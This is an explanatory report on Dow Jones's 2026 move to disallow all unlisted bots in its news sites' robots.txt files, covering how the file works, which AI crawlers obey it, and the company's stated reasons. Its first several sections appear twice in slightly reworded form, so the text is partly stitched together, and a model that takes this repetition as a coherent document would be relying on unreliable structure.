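# Dow Jones's policy of disallowing bots by default on its news sites

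## How websites tell bots what they may read

In May 2026, Dow Jones, the American company that publishes The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, began disallowing all bots (programs that request web pages automatically) on its consumer news sites, except those on an approved list. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reported the change in November, after the company described it to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business. The rule, which is not limited to AI companies' bots, is in the sites' robots.txt, a public text file that lists which pages bots may request. Bots can ignore the file, so the policy's effect depends on which bots obey it and on what other barriers block them from reading articles.

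### Bots and their names

Any software that requests a web page sends the server a short line of text, the User-Agent header, that identifies the software. The header from OpenAI's GPTBot begins much like an ordinary browser's and later includes "GPTBot/1.4". Website owners use the name "GPTBot", the bot's user agent, when they write rules.

Nothing in a request proves that the name a bot gives is true. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems questions about pages on two websites they ran, and put a tag in each page address so that they could match every request to the system behind it. Requests from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, arrived under the names of ordinary browsers on a Mac, so a site owner looking for xAI by name would have found none of them. Each question typically led to six requests, and the requests came from more than a thousand different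 networks. Operators that want website owners to recognise their bots offer better evidence than a name. Google explains how to check its crawlers by internet address, and OpenAI publishes the address ranges of its bots.

Four kinds of bot matter to a news publisher. Search engine crawlers, such as Googlebot, build the index behind ordinary search results. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect text for training AI models. AI search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot, build an index that AI services use to find and cite pages in their answers. User-triggered fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, open a page because someone has just asked an AI system something. Anthropic and Meta divide their AI bots in the same way as OpenAI.

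| Operator | Training crawler | AI search crawler | User-triggered fetcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher |

When crawlers have separate names, a publisher can refuse one use of its text and accept another. A site that disallows GPTBot signals to OpenAI that its text should not be used for training. A site that disallows OAI-SearchBot is left out of ChatGPT's search answers, although a bare link to it may still appear. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a site that disallows GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. Some other companies use a single crawler for ordinary search and AI products, so a publisher cannot separate those uses this way.

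### Reading a robots.txt file

Martijn Koster defined the convention in 1994. Koster, Illyes and colleagues later turned it into a formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

The robots.txt file sits at the top level of a website, where anyone can open it, and consists of groups. Each group begins with one or more "User-agent" lines naming the bots it applies to, followed by the rules for those bots. The publisher writes "Disallow" and a path to ask the bots to stay away from every page whose address on the site begins with that path, or "Allow" and a path to permit them. Every path begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" covers the whole site. If two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path applies. A publisher can write "Disallow: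 /" and then "Allow: /press/" to close everything except the press releases. If no rule in the group matches a page, the bot may request it.

An asterisk in the User-agent line marks the group of rules for all bots that have no group of their own. A bot that follows the standard first looks for a group with its own name. If it finds one, it applies those rules and ignores the asterisk group. Otherwise it applies the asterisk group, and if the file has none, no rules apply to it. Site owners sometimes allow more than they intended as a result. For example, if a site asks all bots to avoid its drafts folder but gives Googlebot a separate group that doesn't mention drafts, Googlebot has permission to read them.

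Now take a news site that wants to appear in Google and doesn't want OpenAI to train on its articles. It could write a blocklist, a rule that admits every bot except those named:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

Or it could write an allowlist, which refuses every bot except those named:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot may read the site under both files, because the allowlist names it and the blocklist has no group for it, which leaves it under the asterisk group that allows all other bots. GPTBot is blocked by name in the blocklist. The allowlist has no group for it, so the asterisk group applies and blocks it there too. Neither file names NewBot, a hypothetical bot launched yesterday that no publisher has heard of. The asterisk group therefore applies in both files, so NewBot may read the site under the blocklist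 but not under the allowlist.

| Bot | Under the blocklist | Under the allowlist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Googlebot | may read (asterisk group) | may read (own group) |
| GPTBot | disallowed (own group) | disallowed (asterisk group) |
| NewBot | may read (asterisk group) | disallowed (asterisk group) |

Only NewBot gets a different result, which is the purpose of a default disallow. With a blocklist, a bot has permission until the publisher learns that it exists, finds out its name and adds it to the file. According to Deck, the bot analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them. With an allowlist, the bot's operator has to ask the publisher for permission instead. But an allowlist also disallows harmless or useful bots that nobody thought to name. If the site above had left out the Googlebot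 group, it would have disallowed Google's search crawler too.

### Requests, server-level blocks and paywalls

The rules in a robots.txt file are requests. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise anyone who needs to control access to use a real security measure, such as a login.

A server-level block works without the bot's cooperation. The website's server, or a delivery network that carries its pages, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, recognises the bot and returns an error code instead of the article, usually 403 ("forbidden"). Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recommends this to sites that want to keep out user-triggered fetchers, because most of these fetchers ignore robots.txt. The server has to recognise a bot to block it, so a block based on the user agent fails against a bot that sends a browser's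 name. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, gives bots hiding this way as one reason many sites use specialised blocking services.

The two methods can also interfere with each other. Anthropic warns that blocking its bots by IP address may stop them from reading robots.txt, so the opt-out may not work reliably. The standard also allows a crawler that receives a 403 error when requesting robots.txt to proceed as though the site had no rules. A publisher that wants to use both methods should therefore leave robots.txt open to everyone.

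A paywall checks whether the visitor has a subscription. The server withholds the full article from anyone who has not logged in, human or bot, regardless of user agent. Free articles, headlines and opening paragraphs remain open, so a publisher that wants bots to leave those alone still needs one of the other two barriers. With some paywalls, though, the server sends the whole article and a script in the reader's browser hides it, so a bot that reads the page's code gets the full text.

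### Which bots follow the file

Operators generally program their search engine, training and AI search crawlers to follow robots.txt. Google states that Googlebot and its other common crawlers "always respect robots.txt rules" when they crawl automatically. OpenAI tells advertisers that its crawlers stop immediately where robots.txt disallows access. The results of outside tests are mostly consistent with the companies' own descriptions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites one in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive AI developers use for training, followed robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier studies with slightly more mixed results. One found that major AI crawlers generally comply. Another found only moderate compliance and traced some of the violations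 to bots using false names, so a forbidden request from "GPTBot" does not always come from OpenAI.

Several operators do not promise that their user-triggered fetchers will comply with robots.txt. OpenAI writes in its documentation for ChatGPT-User that because a user initiates the visit, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules", and Meta that its fetcher may bypass them. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same position, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). PPC Land dates OpenAI's position to 9 December 2025, when the company removed language about compliance from its page on ChatGPT-User. Anthropic, the exception among the large operators, states that all its bots honour robots.txt and that a site can stop Claude from retrieving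 its pages in response to a question by disallowing Claude-User.

The argument for the exemption is that a person who has ChatGPT open an article is doing roughly what a person with a browser does, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. The standard gives this some support, since it addresses "automatic clients known as crawlers". But Chen and colleagues point out that a browser shows the page to the user, whereas a fetcher hands it to software. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and answer other users' questions from the stored copies. Reusing pages this way looks more like building a small index than browsing, and that seems to me the better argument.

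## How websites tell bots what they may read

In May 2026, Dow Jones, the American company that publishes The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, began disallowing all bots (programs that request web pages automatically) on its consumer news sites, except those on an approved list. The rule applies to all bots, not only those of AI companies. Deck (2026) reported the change in November in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, after the company described it to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about the news business. Dow Jones wrote the rule in robots.txt, a public text file on a website that lists which pages bots may request. Bots can ignore the file, so the policy's effect depends on which bots obey it and on what else blocks access to the articles.

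### Bots and their names

Software that requests a web page normally identifies itself in a short line of text called the User-Agent header. The header from OpenAI's GPTBot begins much like an ordinary browser's but later includes "GPTBot/1.4". The name "GPTBot" is the bot's user agent, and website owners use it when they write rules.

The header doesn't prove that the name is true. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems questions about pages on two websites they ran, and put a tag in each page address to match every request to the system behind it. Requests from xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, arrived under the names of ordinary browsers on a Mac, so a site owner could not have found them by looking for xAI's name. There was a median of six requests per question, and together the requests came from more than a thousand networks. Operators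 that want site owners to recognise their bots offer better evidence. Google explains how to check its crawlers by the internet address they come from, and OpenAI publishes the address ranges of its bots.

Four kinds of bot matter to a news publisher. A search engine crawler, such as Googlebot, builds the index behind ordinary search results. A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collects text for training AI models. An AI search crawler, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, builds an index that an AI service uses to find and cite pages in its answers. A user-triggered fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User, opens a page because someone has just asked an AI system a question. Anthropic and Meta divide their AI bots in much the same way as OpenAI.

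| Operator | Training crawler | AI search crawler | User-triggered fetcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher |

Separate bot names let a publisher refuse one use and accept another. Publishers can disallow GPTBot to signal that OpenAI should not train on their text. If they disallow OAI-SearchBot, their site is left out of ChatGPT's search answers, although a bare link to it may still appear. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a site that disallows GPTBot but allows OAI-SearchBot. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes. Some other companies' crawlers serve both ordinary search and AI products, so publishers cannot separate those uses as cleanly.

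### Reading a robots.txt file

Martijn Koster defined the convention in 1994. He, Illyes and colleagues later turned it into a formal standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022.

The robots.txt file sits at the top level of a website, where anyone can open it, and consists of groups. Each group begins with one or more "User-agent" lines naming the bots it applies to, followed by the rules for those bots. A "Disallow" rule is a request to stay away from every page whose address on the site begins with a given path, and an "Allow" rule permits access to such pages. Every path begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" covers the whole site. If two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path applies. A publisher can therefore write "Disallow: /" and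 "Allow: /press/" to close everything except the press releases. If no rule in the group matches a page, the bot may request it.

An asterisk in the User-agent line marks the group for all bots that have no group of their own. A bot that follows the standard first looks for a group with its own name. If it finds one, it applies those rules and ignores the asterisk group. Otherwise it applies the asterisk group, and if the file has none, no rules apply to the bot. So if a site asks all bots to avoid its drafts folder but gives Googlebot a separate group that doesn't mention drafts, Googlebot is allowed to read them.

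Now take a news site that wants to appear in Google and doesn't want OpenAI to train on its articles. It could write a blocklist, a rule that admits every bot except those named:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

Or it could write an allowlist, which refuses every bot except those named:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot may read the site under both files, because the allowlist allows it by name and the blocklist has no group for it, which leaves it under the asterisk group. GPTBot is disallowed by name in the blocklist. The allowlist has no group for GPTBot, so the asterisk group applies and disallows it there too. A new bot that no publisher has heard of, here called NewBot, is not named in either file. The asterisk group therefore applies in both, so NewBot may read the site under the blocklist but not under the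 allowlist.

| Bot | Under the blocklist | Under the allowlist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Googlebot | may read (asterisk group) | may read (own group) |
| GPTBot | disallowed (own group) | disallowed (asterisk group) |
| NewBot | may read (asterisk group) | disallowed (asterisk group) |

Only NewBot gets a different answer, which is what a default disallow is meant to achieve. With a blocklist, a bot has permission until the publisher learns its name and adds it to the file. According to Deck, the bot analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them. With an allowlist, the bot's operator has to ask for permission. The drawback is that harmless or useful bots also lose permission if nobody thought to name them. If the site above had left out the Googlebot group, it would have disallowed Google's search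 crawler too.

### Requests, server-level blocks and paywalls

The rules in a site's robots.txt file are requests. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise sites that need to control access to use a real security measure, such as a login.

A server-level block does not need the bot's cooperation. The website's server, or a delivery network that carries its pages, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, recognises the bot and returns an error code instead of the article, typically 403 ("forbidden"). Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recommends this to sites that want to keep out user-triggered fetchers, because most of them ignore robots.txt. A block based on the user agent fails against a bot that sends a browser's name, and Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, gives this kind of disguise as one reason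 many sites use specialised blocking services.

The two methods can also interfere with each other. Anthropic warns that blocking its bots by IP address may stop them from reading robots.txt, so the opt-out may not work reliably. Under the standard, a crawler that receives a 403 error when it requests robots.txt may proceed as though the site had no rules. A publisher that wants to use both methods should leave robots.txt open to everyone.

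A paywall withholds the full article from any visitor, human or bot, who has not logged in with a subscription, whatever the visitor's user agent. Free articles, headlines and opening paragraphs remain open, so a publisher that wants bots to leave those alone still needs robots.txt or a server-level block. Some paywalls instead send the whole article and cover it with a script in the reader's browser, so a bot that reads the page's code gets the full text.

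### Which bots follow the file

Operators generally program their search engine, training and AI search crawlers to follow robots.txt. Google says that Googlebot and its other common crawlers "always respect robots.txt rules" when they crawl automatically. OpenAI says in its advice to advertisers that its crawlers stop immediately where robots.txt disallows access. Several AI companies have promised to follow a shared robots.txt rule against AI training. Fox expects the rule in early 2027.

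These are the companies' own descriptions, but outside tests have mostly supported them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive AI developers use for training, obeyed the files. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises earlier work with slightly more mixed results. One study found that major AI crawlers generally comply. Another found only moderate compliance and traced some of the violations to bots using false names, so a forbidden request from "GPTBot" may not come from OpenAI.

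Several operators do not promise that their user-triggered fetchers will comply with robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT-User says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a user initiates the visit. Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules", and Meta that its fetcher may bypass them. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same position as OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). PPC Land dates OpenAI's position to 9 December 2025, when the company removed language about compliance from its page on ChatGPT-User. Anthropic, by contrast, states that its bots honour robots.txt, and that a site which disallows Claude-User will stop Claude from retrieving its pages in response to a question.

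The argument for the exemption is that a person who has ChatGPT open an article is doing roughly what a person with a browser does, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. The standard partly supports this, because it addresses "automatic clients known as crawlers". But Chen and colleagues point out that a browser shows the page to the user, whereas a fetcher hands it to software. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use the stored copies to answer other users' questions. Doing so is closer to building a small index than to browsing, which considerably weakens the comparison.

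In the same tests, which ran from September to November 2026, Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. Chen and colleagues saw no robots.txt requests from ChatGPT-User and none that they could attribute to xAI. Their test sites allowed every bot, so the experiment could not show whether any bot would obey a refusal. But a bot that never requests the file can hardly follow it unless another of the company's bots shares the rules with it.

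TollBit, a company that sells bot monitoring and content licensing, found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached disallowed pages, according to PPC Land. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the sites that had named it in robots.txt. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has said about following robots.txt, so the ChatGPT-User figure mostly reflects a policy that OpenAI had announced. Digiday reported an earlier TollBit finding that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 went against robots.txt. That figure is a share of all scrapes by AI bots, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15%.

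### The first AI blocklists

News publishers began naming AI crawlers in their robots.txt files in 2023. On 7 August of that year, OpenAI released its latest crawlers with instructions for disallowing them, and Google offered its own opt-out on 28 September. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, tracked the response using archived robots.txt files from the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% of these sites disallowed OpenAI's crawlers and 24% disallowed Google's AI crawler. The share disallowing OpenAI's crawlers ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland, and was 57% among newspapers and magazines and 31% among outlets that began online. No site that had disallowed either company's crawler allowed it again during the year.

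The institute's count includes sites that disallowed all crawlers. Some publishers in Mexico and Poland had done that since before AI crawlers existed, so disallowing bots by default is older than the dispute over AI, even if few large news sites did it.

More recent counts are higher, though they use different samples and definitions and don't form a trend. Search Engine Journal cites a January 2026 analysis by the marketing company BuzzStream, in which 79% of top news publishers disallowed at least one AI training bot. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a study in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler of any kind, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

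Default disallows remained rare. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey of 100 newspaper sites by a company that sells web scraping tools, found that 51 disallowed GPTBot and 86 had some "Disallow" rule in the asterisk group. Zyte reads such a rule as a restrictive default, but that seems too strong, because only 3 of the 100 told bots to stay away from the entire site. Most of the rest had presumably closed off particular sections and left the articles open.

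## Dow Jones: what changed in May 2026 and what the company said in November

Dow Jones is the business news and information division of News Corp, which also owns the book publisher HarperCollins, property listing sites, and newspapers in Britain and Australia. It earns most of the group's profits, according to Axios' *Dow Jones projects $1 billion EBITDA within five years* (2026). The new default of disallowing bots covers the company's free and paid consumer news sites. These presumably include Investor's Business Daily, which Roush (2026) lists among the company's titles in *Dow Jones shuts the door on unwelcome bots*.

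Subscribers pay for much of this journalism. The Rebooting, a newsletter about the media business, reported in May 2026 that the Journal had 4.5 million paid subscriptions and Dow Jones had 6.3 million in total. Advertising fell from 48% of News Corp's revenue in 2014 to 16% in 2025. A company with that mix loses less revenue from a missed page view than a publisher that depends on advertising, so it risks less by blocking a bot that might have brought it a few readers.

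Deck gives no exact day for the May change. Anyone could read the new rules in the sites' robots.txt files after that, but Nieman Lab did not publish the company's explanation until 24 November. Later reports, such as Editor and Publisher's *Dow Jones disallows bots by default as publishers demand control* (2026), summarise Deck's article, so a single interview is the only source for the company's reasons.

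### What is on the Journal's list

The Journal's file allows more than 60 bots by name. Among them, Deck identifies search engine crawlers and three scrapers operated by OpenAI, which has a licence with News Corp worth more than $250 million.

Deck doesn't name the three, but they are very probably GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, had checked those names a few months earlier for *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, which compares the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers as of 14 July 2026. It classed all three crawlers as "Allowed" on the Journal's site, meaning that they could access every part of it. Other publishers with OpenAI agreements were more restrictive. The Associated Press disallowed GPTBot entirely and limited the other two, and the Financial Times limited all three to parts of its site. All 70 publishers gave Googlebot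 at least some access, so Google's search crawler must be among those the Journal admits.

That leaves more than 50 bots on the list, some of which presumably have little to do with search or AI. Known Agents sorts bots into categories that include fetchers that build link previews for other apps, crawlers that check pages for advertisers, and security scanners. A news site that sells advertising and wants its links to look right on social media has practical reasons to admit some of each. None of the coverage lists which of these the Journal admits.

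Nor did Deck or the outlets that picked up the story report how the list treats five other cases:

- **Meta.** News Corp announced a licence with Meta in March 2026, so its bots are obvious candidates.
- **Google-Extended.** Publishers use this name in robots.txt to refuse the use of their pages for training Google's Gemini models and for supporting Gemini's answers. Refusing it has no effect on a site's place in Google Search.
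- **Anthropic.** The Rebooting's list of News Corp's AI licences in May had OpenAI, Bloomberg, Microsoft and Meta, but not Anthropic.
- **Perplexity.** Dow Jones is suing the company.
- **Archive crawlers.** These include the Wayback Machine's, which preserves old versions of pages, and Common Crawl's.

Any of these bots missing from the list is disallowed by default. Other publishers' files show that the list of licences isn't a reliable guide to which bots are allowed. USA Today has a reported agreement with Meta but disallows two of Meta's AI bots. El País belongs to a group with a Perplexity partnership but disallows PerplexityBot. As FT Strategies points out, a publisher can deliver licensed articles through a private feed, a programming interface or an archive, so the partner doesn't need to crawl the public site. Meta's bots could therefore be missing from the Journal's list even though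 Meta pays for the articles.

### What the change added and what it relaxed

The Journal was disallowing AI bots well before May. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reported on 22 January that the Journal and the New York Post, another News Corp title, were among the large news sites whose robots.txt disallowed every AI bot in BuzzStream's survey.

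BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* lists the 11 names its survey covered. Three were OpenAI's, three Anthropic's and two Perplexity's. The others were Common Crawl's CCBot, Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, which is Apple's equivalent of Google-Extended. BuzzStream did not test Googlebot or any of Meta's bots.

| Bots | The Journal's file in the January survey | After the May change |
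| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's three bots | disallowed | allowed |
| The other eight names tested | disallowed | disallowed unless on the list |
| Meta's AI bots | not tested | disallowed unless on the list |
| Googlebot | not tested | at least some access |
| Bots that Dow Jones had never named | allowed | disallowed |

The new default may have changed nothing for the best-known AI companies. The Journal had already disallowed crawlers such as ClaudeBot by name, and they are still disallowed unless Dow Jones chose to add them to the list. OpenAI is the only AI company whose status is known to have changed, and its bots gained access, although headlines described the publisher as blocking bots.

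Dow Jones began allowing OpenAI's bots sometime between the January survey, when they were disallowed, and 14 July, when they were allowed. It most likely did so in May, when it drew up the list, but it could have admitted them earlier. OpenAI had a licence before its bots were allowed. *Why WSJ’s parent is suing — and working with — AI companies* (Roush, 2025) quotes Dow Jones's chief revenue officer, Josh Stinchcomb, mentioning the OpenAI deal in August 2025. The Journal's robots.txt therefore disallowed a company that had paid for its articles for some months, though OpenAI may have received them by another route during that period.

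The last row of the table shows what the default added, and the gap it closed was probably large. For its *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard*, Known Agents tests the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading publishers every day against all the AI scrapers it knows. On average, the publishers' rules cover 21% of those scrapers. The Journal's rules may have covered more than that before May, but a hand-kept list is unlikely to have covered nearly all of them.

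The missing names are obscure, but they matter. Known Agents counts both training crawlers and the crawlers of what it calls AI data providers as AI scrapers. These providers are companies that collect web pages and supply them to AI systems as a service. Tobitt notes that an AI company can get around a publisher's robots.txt by having a third party scrape the site. The default disallow covers these companies' crawlers, along with many bots unrelated to AI. The crawlers of search marketing companies, for example, account for about a fifth of the bot traffic that Known Agents measures.

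### The reasons Dow Jones gave

Nolly Evans, the company's chief development officer, gave Nieman Lab two reasons for the change and described what it was meant to achieve.

The first reason is that bots are now used for a different purpose. Evans said bot traffic has moved from "discovery-oriented use cases" towards systems that can "ingest, summarize, or otherwise benefit from our content" without any relationship with the publisher. Search engines copied articles and sent readers to them in return, but an AI summary may leave readers with no reason to visit. The second reason is what Evans described as "astronomical growth" in visits from bots while human referrals and traffic to news sites fall.

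Evans said the change is meant to signal to other companies that "they must negotiate and partner directly with us for content access." Evans did not present it as a barrier. Deck says publishers also disallow bots by default to make scraping harder and to reduce the load on their servers, but Evans mentioned neither motive.

A signal of this kind works better with an allowlist than with a blocklist. In January the Journal's file had the same rules for OpenAI, which had a licence, as for Anthropic and Perplexity, which had none that News Corp had announced. An AI company reading it would have had no sign that paying made any difference. Now the file disallows bots by default but allows those of a company that pays. The default also removes an excuse, since the operator of an obscure scraper could point out that a blocklist did not mention its bot, and might take that for consent. FT Strategies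 cautions that the absence of a rule was never legal permission, but a default that covers unnamed bots leaves less room for that argument.

FT Strategies gives another reason to maintain robots.txt even if some bots ignore it, which is that the file puts the publisher's position on record. Licensing deals are mostly confidential, whereas robots.txt is public and machine-readable, and copies of it can be dated. The publisher could use that record before a regulator or in a negotiation. Known Agents similarly argues that each publisher's bargaining position improves as more publishers refuse AI bots. Both firms have a commercial interest in these arguments, since FT Strategies sells advice to publishers and Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files automatically. The argument about the public record still seems sound, because it depends only on the file being public.

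The list mostly matches Dow Jones's reasoning. Search engine crawlers still help readers find its articles, and OpenAI has a relationship with the company. Google fits less well. Tobitt notes that refusing Google-Extended does not keep a publisher's articles out of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places in its search results. Only refusing Googlebot would do that, but it would also remove the publisher from ordinary Google search. By admitting Googlebot, Dow Jones lets Google do some of the summarising that it gives as its reason for refusing others.

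### Testing the traffic claim

Deck reports no figures from Evans for Dow Jones's own sites. For context, Deck cites Known Agents, which attributed about 34% of page views in its index over the previous 90 days to bots. It classed about 29% of that bot traffic as AI-related, or roughly one in ten of all page views.

Deck describes the sample behind these numbers as more than 5,000 randomly selected websites. But Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* describes them as websites that use two of the company's own products, one that tracks bots and one that tracks visitors arriving from AI chat services. The company may pick at random among its customers. Either way, the sites' owners had already decided that bots were worth measuring, and nothing suggests that many of the sites are news sites, let alone large ones with subscriptions.

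The company sells tools for identifying and controlling bots as well as analytics, so it benefits when website owners worry about bots. That makes it more telling that its own data show no surge in the overall share of bots.

| Known Agents' figures | Bots' share of visits | AI-related share of bot traffic | AI-related bots' share of all visits (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | about 40% | 29% | about 12% |
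| 90 days to late November 2026, as Deck reports | about 34% | about 29% | about 10% |

The 2025 row comes from Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review*. An older edition of the index, *Global Bot & LLM Traffic*, published when the company was called Dark Visitors, put bots at 39%. Another reading of the current index put bots at 35%, slightly down on the previous 90 days, and the AI-related part of their traffic at 28%, up 11%. The fall from 40% to 34% may mean little, because the set of customers changes over time and the 2025 figure describes the average website, but there is no sign that the bots' share has risen.

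The number of bot visits can grow even when the bots' share of traffic holds steady or falls slightly. If a site's traffic doubles from one million visits a month to two million while the bots' share slips from 40% to 35%, bot visits rise from 400,000 to 700,000. But human visits also rise in that example, from 600,000 to 1.3 million, whereas Evans said they were falling. If bot visits soar while human visits fall, the bots' share must rise. Evans's two claims can both be true of news sites, but they can't both be true of the sites in this index, where the bots' share held steady.

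Other measurements support Evans's account better. Fortune (2026) reported in July that bots made up more than half of web traffic, over a year earlier than Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had predicted in March. It also cited a 597% increase in traffic from scrapers. The gap between a third and a half shows how much such estimates depend on which websites a company can see and what it counts as a visit. On the evidence available, bots make up a large part of web traffic, and some kinds of bot traffic are growing very fast. Only Dow Jones can document whether the growth at the Journal has been "astronomical".

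The index gives firmer support to the complaint that AI services send few visitors back. AI chat services account for 0.1% of human visits to the sites in it. At the 35% reading for bots, about 350 of every 1,000 visits to a typical site come from bots, and about 98 of those are AI-related. The other 650 come from people, and fewer than one of those comes from an AI chat service. That is about 150 visits by AI-related bots for each human visitor AI chat services send.

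The comparison is a little unfair because training crawlers don't send readers to sites. User-triggered fetchers make up 3.8% of the bot traffic, or about 13 of the 350 visits. Counting only those fetchers, there are still about 20 automated visits for each human one. These numbers show that AI chat services can't currently replace many of the readers whom search engines used to send. They don't establish that referrals to news sites are falling, since they leave out search engines and the index has no separate figures for news.

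### Whether Dow Jones needs to guard its journalism

In early July 2026, a few months before the disclosure, the media journalist Ulrike Langer described Dow Jones's approach to AI in almost the opposite terms. She compared three publishers in a newsletter and concluded that Dow Jones could let AI agents have its journalism because it had decided that "the journalism was never the thing worth guarding." In her view, the money is in proprietary data and in tools that customers build into their daily work.

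Almar Latour, the chief executive of Dow Jones, is aiming for $1 billion in annual profit within five years of March 2026. He plans to combine news, data, analytics and events around a single subject, such as energy or geopolitical risk, so that each product leads customers to the next. Latour told Axios in 2024 that Dow Jones had spent well over a billion dollars on data and companies connected with the energy transition, including OPIS, which supplies fuel prices. In 2025 it added Dragonfly Intelligence and Oxford Analytica, which analyse political and security risks, and a supplier of data on charging stations for electric cars. A chatbot with access to today's Journal can summarise an article about oil, but it cannot reproduce the price database that a trading firm pays for. Langer therefore treats the articles as a way to attract customers to more valuable products.

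The claim that Dow Jones is relaxed about the articles themselves has weaker support. It relies on a remark by Scott Havens, the company's chief growth officer, that people might one day read the Journal "through OpenAI, Anthropic or whatever." Havens made the remark to The Rebooting, which published it on 26 May, in the same month as the robots.txt change, and the full version is more cautious. Havens could imagine "a world where potentially if consumers suggest they want this" it might happen, and he compared it with the way Dow Jones already works with Apple and Google. He was describing a possible distribution deal, and a publisher can want one without wanting unlicensed bots on its site.

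Langer wrote before Dow Jones had explained its new default. Langer's account and the company's conflict if both are taken literally, since a company with no wish to guard its articles would have little reason to disallow every bot it had not approved. They are much easier to reconcile if the issue is payment. Stinchcomb said in August 2025 that if AI companies use Dow Jones's content, "we need to be properly paid for it." Thomson told Axios that News Corp's material is valuable input for AI firms and called the group a "reliable supplier". On this reading, Dow Jones is willing to let AI companies use its articles under contract, and it disallows bots by default to get other companies to sign one.

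The strategy Langer describes helps explain why Dow Jones can take this position, since a publisher with other sources of profit can refuse a poor offer and wait for a better one. But the articles do more than attract customers to the data business. Millions of people pay to read them, and AI companies pay to use them. An AI service that gave away the substance of the Journal's reporting would threaten both sources of revenue.

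Dow Jones also earns money from licensing other publishers' work. Its Factiva division, which supplies companies with news and research from more than 30,000 sources, runs a marketplace where publishers license articles for use in corporate customers' AI tools. Nearly 5,000 publishers had joined by February 2025, up from 2,000 six months earlier, according to Axios' *Dow Jones expands AI marketplace to nearly 5,000 publishers* (2025). If AI companies could take articles freely from the open web, the marketplace would have much less to sell. So Dow Jones benefits when AI developers are expected to pay for news in general, in addition to what it can charge for the Journal.

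The unreported part of the Journal's list could still change this assessment. Anthropic is a useful test because Havens named it as a possible route to the Journal, but The Rebooting did not list it as a licensee. Langer's reading would be much stronger if Anthropic's bots were on the list without a contract. If the list includes only licensed companies, search engines and routine services, the policy is what Evans described.

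### The same default at other News Corp titles

Several of News Corp's newspapers outside Dow Jones also disallow all bots by default. Deck lists The Times, The Sun and The Scottish Sun in Britain, and The Australian, The Daily Telegraph in Sydney and the Herald Sun in Melbourne. Only about 2% of the 1,000 English-language publishers that Known Agents follows do this, and News Corp owns many of those sites.

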